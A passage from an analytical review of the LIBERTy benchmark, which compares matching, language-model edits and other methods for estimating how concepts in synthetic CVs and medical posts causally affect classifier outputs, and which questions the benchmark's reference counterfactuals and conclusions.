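| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
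| Matching on predicted probabilities for every concept | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching baseline from CEBaB | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease detection, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On CEBaB, ChatGPT's edits had about half the error of the matching baseline, but here Gemini's edits did no better than uninformed guesses. Guessing the order of two effects at random would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5. Always predicting a tiny effect in a random direction would give an error of about 0.55, judging by the average size of the measured effects.

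The edits did somewhat better than that on workplace violence (0.47 and 0.58) and much worse on disease detection (0.67 and 0.36). For Llama 3.1 on disease detection, their order-faithfulness was 0.10, which is much worse than guessing and hard to explain for real edits. Exact ties between predicted effects would probably count as errors, which might explain some of the shortfall, but Toker and colleagues don't discuss the figure.

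Another exception, in the other direction, is GPT-4o's screening of CVs, where edits had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43 against 0.50 for the best of the matching methods.

### Do human references reward imitation?

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people made CEBaB's references. People editing a review change the relevant words and leave the rest alone, and language models do much the same. A method could therefore score well by editing as people do, even if the diner's review would have changed differently. In LIBERTy, the second text follows from equations that the editing model has never seen.

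This is a plausible account of CEBaB. It also fits Gat and colleagues' benchmark of tweets, where a language model wrote the references and edits again beat matching.

This explanation accounts for too little of LIBERTy. Someone who deletes the mention of fever from a forum post should make influenza less likely, even without knowing any equations. Other differences between the two benchmarks are therefore worth checking.

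A minimal edit comes closer to a concept's direct effect than to its total effect. An editor who upgrades the degree may leave the job history alone. Even an editor who knew LIBERTy's equations couldn't be sure whether to change it, because the noise can't be recovered from the text. For the candidate above, there is a roughly even chance that a master's would have come with more experience.

But this can't be the main cause. In disease detection, where edits did worst, five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept, so their total and direct effects are equal. The CEBaB baseline also looks for matches with the same values for all the other concepts, so it estimates the direct effect, yet it beat edits on all three datasets.

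The comparison of prompts doesn't settle the matter either. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CVs and used one that names the concepts to keep fixed and those that may change. They call it the best of the four, but its error of 0.57 was only the third lowest. "Fix All" had the lowest, at 0.54. The printed "Fix All" prompt lists all the concepts but allows related ones to change, so its lower error doesn't show that editing for direct effects works better.

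GPT-4o wrote the test texts, their counterfactuals and the candidate matches, while Gemini wrote the edits. Three of the explained models had also learned from GPT-4o's texts, so they may have reacted to Gemini's style. Reber and colleagues address this problem with a second rewrite, but LIBERTy used only one rewrite for its edits.

If style were the cause, edits should do relatively better on models that never trained on GPT-4o's texts. They did for CVs, but not for the other two datasets. On CVs, the average error for the three trained models was 0.57 with edits and 0.40 with the CEBaB baseline. For Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, it was 0.45 with edits and 0.54 with the baseline. Matching had a further advantage, since Toker and colleagues averaged three matches for each text and describe no such averaging for edits.

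GPT-4o writes each reference counterfactual from scratch, so it also changes details unrelated to the concept. In one printed pair, the candidate's socioeconomic background goes from low to medium, but the second CV also adds leading teams and raising client engagement. In another, the patient no longer has general weakness, but the new post adds that she struggles to keep up with her niece and nephew's "youthful energy". A careful editor would have deleted only the sentence about tiredness, and LIBERTy would count any resulting difference in the model's output as the editor's error.

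By Toker and colleagues' definition, GPT-4o is part of the process, so its choice of words is part of the effect. They call the references "silver" rather than gold because the texts are synthetic. But no explanation method could predict GPT-4o's accidental choices of words for a single text.

Averaging over many texts should remove most of these accidents. Yet when the task was to rank the concepts by overall importance, edits still put only 62% of pairs of concepts in the right order, compared with 84% for the best matching method. Accidents therefore don't explain the whole gap, although averaging wouldn't remove a consistent difference in style.

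### Does the matching encoder resemble the explained model?

The best matching method uses a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label, and one of the explained models is also a DeBERTa trained to predict the label. Toker and colleagues don't state whether the two are the same trained network. The errors, averaged over the three datasets, differ a great deal between explained models:

| Explained model | Matching, label-trained encoder | Matching baseline from CEBaB | Edits |
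|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Without DeBERTa, the averages are 0.39, 0.47 and 0.56. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the resemblance, but the best method's lead over the baseline shrinks from 0.11 to 0.08.

The 0.16 is also odd given the results on CEBaB, where matching with a label-trained encoder was no better than random, probably because it picked reviews with nearly the same rating as the original. An encoder that closely resembles the explained model should be most prone to this, yet it did best on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task gives the encoder more meaningful neighbours, but that doesn't explain why the same idea failed on CEBaB.

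For workplace violence, the error was only 0.11. Gat and colleagues got a similarly low error from matching (0.09) when they added the human edits to the pool of candidates. LIBERTy's texts for explanation methods contain no counterfactuals, so its low error needs another explanation.

### Choosing a reference

The right reference depends on the purpose, because human edits and LIBERTy's pairs describe different interventions. Human edits show how a model responds when someone revises an existing text, while LIBERTy's pairs show how it responds when GPT-4o writes a new text from different facts. An employer who wants to know whether applicants could gain by rewording their CVs needs something like the human edits. To learn how the model would treat applicants if they had studied longer, the employer needs CVs in which their work experience changes too, so a minimal edit is the wrong reference.

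LIBERTy's strongest result is therefore that success on CEBaB doesn't carry over to other kinds of counterfactual. It hasn't shown that language models' edits are poor estimates in general. A fairer test would have people edit some of LIBERTy's texts and would then score every method against both references. It would also have GPT-4o write the edits, with a second rewrite to cancel changes of style.

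*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also uses existing inputs rather than edits, because unconstrained edits can drift away from natural data. Its counterfactuals differ from the original in several features at once, so they can't isolate one concept, but they suit its aim of testing whether a model's own explanations help to predict its behaviour. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) judge explanations of image models with a surrogate that computes the output from the concepts. This tests how well the concepts reconstruct the output, not how the model responds to a changed image. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) uses counterfactuals to learn a causal graph for a language model's predictions, whereas LIBERTy's researchers wrote their graphs by hand.

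### How strongly did the models respond?

LIBERTy's pairs can also be used without any explanation method, to measure how much each concept affects a model. These are the sensitivity scores (out of a maximum of 2) for some of the CV concepts, with the effect on the true label in the last column:

| Concept | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
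| Race | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Gender | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| Age | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| Education | 1.297 | 1.143 | 0.799 | 0.437 | 0.679 | 1.357 |
| Experience | 0.285 | 0.168 | 0.756 | 0.381 | 0.727 | 0.866 |
| Certificates | 0.732 | 0.443 | 0.425 | 0.329 | 0.227 | 0.599 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that, of the trained models, Qwen 2.5 best reflects the causal structure. That holds for workplace violence, but across all eight CV concepts, DeBERTa's scores are closer to the true effects on average.

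GPT-4o responded less to race, gender and age than any of the trained models did, even though its prompt told it to use demographic information. Toker and colleagues believe OpenAI's safety training caused this, but they didn't test it, and their other results cast doubt on it. GPT-4o also responded weakly to certificates, which nobody would train a model to ignore. In the workplace violence dataset, it had the strongest response to race of all five models, at 0.724, compared with a true effect of 0.484.

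GPT-4o may respond less than DeBERTa to race and gender simply because it responds less to education. In the CV equations, race and gender affect the other concepts only through education. GPT-4o's response to education is about half of DeBERTa's, and so are its responses to race (58%) and gender (48%). A weaker response to education would produce this pattern without any special treatment of race or gender.

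The scores can't separate these explanations because they measure total effects. To test whether GPT-4o responds to race itself, someone would have to change race in LIBERTy's equations, hold education and its effects fixed, and regenerate the CVs.
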